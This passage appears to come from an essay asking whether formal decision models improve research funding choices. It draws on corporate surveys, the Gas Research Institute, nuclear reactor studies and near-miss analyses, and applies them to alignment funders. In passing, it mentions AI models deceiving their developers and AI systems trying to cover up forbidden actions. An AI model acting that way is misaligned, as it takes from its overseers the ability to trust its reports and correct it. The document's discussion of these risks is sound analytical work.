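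Suppose 50 companies in weak markets have portfolios rated 4 out of 10, and 50 in strong markets have portfolios rated 6, whichever method they use. If 40 of the companies in weak markets use financial methods and the other 10 use scoring, and these numbers are reversed in strong markets, the average rating will be 4.4 for financial methods and 5.6 for scoring. A survey would find a clear advantage for scoring, even though switching to it would not raise any company's rating.

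The performance measures also favour some methods. A company that first divides its budget according to its strategy will end up with projects that match the strategy, while one that uses financial methods to maximise returns may score badly on strategic fit without having made a mistake. This can't explain why projects at companies using financial methods also seemed less valuable, but managers' opinions might. Cooper and colleagues grouped companies partly by what their managers thought of their portfolio management, and a manager who likes a method may also think well of the projects it selects.

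### Three calculations in one category

The surveys put very different calculations in the same category. Suppose a product costs $2 million to develop and has a 40% chance of working. If it works, launching it costs another $5 million, and it then has a 60% chance of earning $30 million. Otherwise it earns nothing.

- An NPV that assumes everything succeeds is 30 − 2 − 5 = $23 million.
- If the company commits to both costs at the start, the expected value is 0.4 × 0.6 × 30 − 7 = $0.2 million.
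- If the company pays for the launch only when the product works, the expected value is 0.4 × (0.6 × 30 − 5) − 2 = $3.2 million.

Cooper and Edgett criticise net present value for ignoring probabilities and treating the investment as all or nothing. They recommend calculating each project's expected commercial value, which accounts for the probability of success and the option to stop between stages, and ranking projects by that value divided by research cost. This ranking worked very well in simulations with random sets of projects. A research funder can use the same calculation for a pilot followed by a main project.

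The survey counts all three calculations as financial methods, along with payback time, which is how long a project takes to earn back its cost. If most companies in this category used the simpler measures, their poor results are weak evidence about models that include probabilities and the option to stop.

Cooper and Edgett blame the data rather than the financial methods themselves, because companies have to choose projects before they have reliable figures for sales and costs. If Cooper and Edgett are right, alignment funders have reason to worry, since their figures are much less reliable than those for a new consumer product.

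Scoring models and financial models both rely on guesses about the future. One possible reason scoring models do better is that they add their inputs, while financial models multiply them. If five inputs are each typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of almost five. Cooper and Edgett's example of a scoring model has 19 criteria, each rated from 1 to 10. If each rating is typically wrong by two points, and the errors are again independent, the average rating is typically wrong by less than half a point.

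An average score is stable, but it may measure the wrong thing, because benefits multiply. A project with excellent prospects on 18 criteria and no chance of working is worthless, yet its average score would be high. Cooper and Edgett also acknowledge that scores tend to bunch in the middle, with every project getting 60 out of 100. They prefer to have managers rank the projects against one another on each criterion. Ratings also bunched together in the expert surveys of alignment research.

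### Why nobody has run a controlled comparison

None of these cases includes a controlled comparison of choices made with and without explicit models. To run one, a company would randomly assign each decision to people using models or to people using its usual method, then compare the results years later.

One obstacle to testing whether models improve a company's choice of projects is the number of projects required. Suppose 25% of projects succeed under the usual method and models would raise this to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the company would need about 1,250 projects in each group. At 50 new projects a year, that would take 50 years. If models raised the success rate to 40%, about 150 projects per group would be enough, and the company could start them all within six years. Both comparisons count every success equally, although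 a few may provide most of the value.

Companies are therefore unlikely to notice a modest improvement or a modest harm by looking at their own records. Cooper and Sommer report that member companies of a research-management association rated their own ability to pick the right projects at four out of ten. Those companies had plenty of experience, but people learn little from experience when results arrive late and nobody sees what the rejected projects would have done.

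### Publicly minded research

Organisations have also used models to help choose research for purposes other than their own profit. The Gas Research Institute, which planned research for the American natural gas industry, is one of the closest parallels to an alignment funder. It used a formal appraisal method in its annual planning for many years, according to an account by Burnett and colleagues that Keefer and colleagues summarise.

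For each project, the institute estimated the expected benefit at several levels of funding, using people's judgments of the chances of technical and commercial success. It then compared the extra benefit from each increase in funding with the extra cost. The model of direction A follows nearly the same steps, using the chance of a usable result and the chance of adoption.

Burnett and colleagues estimated the long-term benefits of using this method at tens of billions of dollars, and called the estimate conservative. Benefits of this size to a whole industry are possible, but it is difficult to separate the value of the research from the value of the method used to choose it. Many of the best projects would probably have won funding under any sensible process, so only the improvement over that process counts in favour of the method. Alignment research is also harder to value than a commercial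 product, because an alignment method has users but no price that reflects the catastrophes it prevents.

An office of the US Department of Energy used a decision-analysis system to rank competing research projects on environmental clean-up from fiscal 2000 to 2002, and officials mentioned the system in testimony to Congress. This is evidence that public agencies will use such methods, but not that the methods are worth using. An agency that has to defend its spending in public may value a written calculation even if it would have chosen the same projects without one.

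The department also compared 13 ways to dispose of surplus plutonium from nuclear weapons. The analysts evaluated each technology and calculated the benefits of pursuing several at once, and the department eventually recommended developing two of the preferred ones in parallel. An alignment funder faces a similar choice when two directions might fail for different reasons. Keefer and colleagues say the analysis supported the recommendation, which could mean that it changed officials' minds or that it gave them reasons for something they already wanted to do.

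Decision analysis had a clearer effect in a smaller case, where analysts studied how often to replace the cylinders in nuclear power stations' emergency diesel generators. Nobody had run maintenance tests, so the analysts used experts' judgments instead and updated them with Bayes' rule. As a result, management waited significantly longer between scheduled replacements. Engineers can keep counting generator failures, so they will find out if the new interval is too long.

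An oil company used the value of information to decide where to send its geologists. Its system ranked areas by the company's expected gain from exploring them. Geologists would have struggled to give probabilities for unexplored areas, so they rated features they could assess easily, and the system converted the ratings into the quantities needed for the ranking. Something similar might help alignment researchers who can describe a proposal's features more confidently than its chance of success. But it would require knowing how those features relate to success, which requires a record of past projects.

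The company used the system only twice. Oil prices then collapsed, and the company moved from exploring new areas to extracting oil from those it already had. An alignment funder should expect its models to go out of date quickly too, and shouldn't spend two years building one for decisions that AI progress may make irrelevant in six months.

### Disasters with almost no history

Reactor safety is closer to AI risk in one respect, because its analysts are mainly concerned with rare accidents. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission updated its reactor safety study in NUREG-1150, its analysts collected about 1,000 probability distributions from about 40 experts. Ralph Keeney and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who led this effort, concluded that people can carry out an elicitation of this size if they are convinced it matters, and recommended a seven-step procedure for future studies.

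The project shows that a funder could get numbers for a very large model of alignment research, such as the network that the Modeling Transformative AI Risks team hoped to fill in, but it doesn't show that the numbers would be right. Keeney and von Winterfeldt's experts knew the physics of the reactors and could draw on tests of individual parts. The factors that could contribute to an AI catastrophe, such as a model's tendency to deceive its developers, are much less well understood.

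Accident records also provide more evidence about reactors than about the world as a whole. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. A record of about 2,600 reactor-years without a serious accident is ten times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one. A fleet of 400 similar reactors would accumulate that many reactor-years in six and a half years.

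Forecasts of AI catastrophe can be checked against only one world. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the worried group put it at 20%. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, that result will be only about 1.25 times as likely under the sceptics' estimate as under the worried group's, so 75 years of waiting would give only weak evidence for the sceptics.

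Near misses can add some evidence. GCRI's analysis of the probability of nuclear war draws on 60 historical incidents. Such incidents help show how often the world comes close to war, but they leave open how often a close call would lead to one. If none of 60 similar incidents had led to war, the chance of war in each could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Real incidents also differ from one another, so even that limit is uncertain. Similarly, researchers can count the times AI systems have tried to cover up forbidden actions, but they can't tell from the count how likely a similar attempt by a stronger system would be to end in disaster.

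Good analysis may also go unused. Seth Baum, GCRI's director, admits spending too much time on analysis and too little with decision-makers, partly because funders and universities reward publications. Baum recommends beginning with a small analysis and involving decision-makers from the start. Keefer and colleagues' summary of a simulated nuclear accident gives a practical reason for this. Decision analysis helped a group explain and justify urgent decisions, but people unfamiliar with the method might lose confidence in the results.

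Companies have an advantage because the people who assess projects can also decide which ones to fund. SmithKline Beecham's selection panel debated the valuations itself and then used them to allocate the money. Menke asked managers from 44 organisations to rate 50 good practices for choosing projects, and ensuring that the process determines where resources go received one of the three highest average scores, 6.4 out of 7. An alignment funder that models its own grants can meet this condition more easily than an outside researcher who publishes a model and hopes somebody will use it.

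### How closely the cases resemble alignment research

The table compares the cases on the conditions that matter most for learning whether a model helped. It also includes rough judgments of how closely each case resembles alignment research. In general, the cases with the quickest and clearest results resemble it least.

| Case | How soon results appear | Quality of the data | Comparison group | Resemblance to alignment research |
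|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kodak and DuPont strategies | After years, and only for the strategy chosen | Mostly forecasts of profit | None | Low, because profits eventually show how the chosen strategy did |
| SmithKline Beecham's drug projects | After many years | Expert judgment, later checked by clinical trials | None; analysts valued the alternatives only on paper | Moderate, because advocates supply the information and results come late |
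| P&G's new products | Within a few years of launch | Forecasts checked against actual value | None | Low, because P&G can measure sales |
| Survey of 205 companies | Soon, if managers rate their current projects | Ratings of portfolios, open to bias | Yes, but companies chose their own methods | Low to moderate, because most projects were commercial products |
| Gas Research Institute | After years | Judged chances of technical and commercial success | None | Fairly high in method, but the benefits are easier to measure |
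| Emergency diesel generators | Within years, from counts of failures | Expert judgment in place of tests | None | Low, because the same part fails repeatedly |
| NUREG-1150 reactor study | Over thousands of reactor-years | About 1,000 distributions from experts, plus known physics | None | High for estimating rare disasters, low for choosing research |
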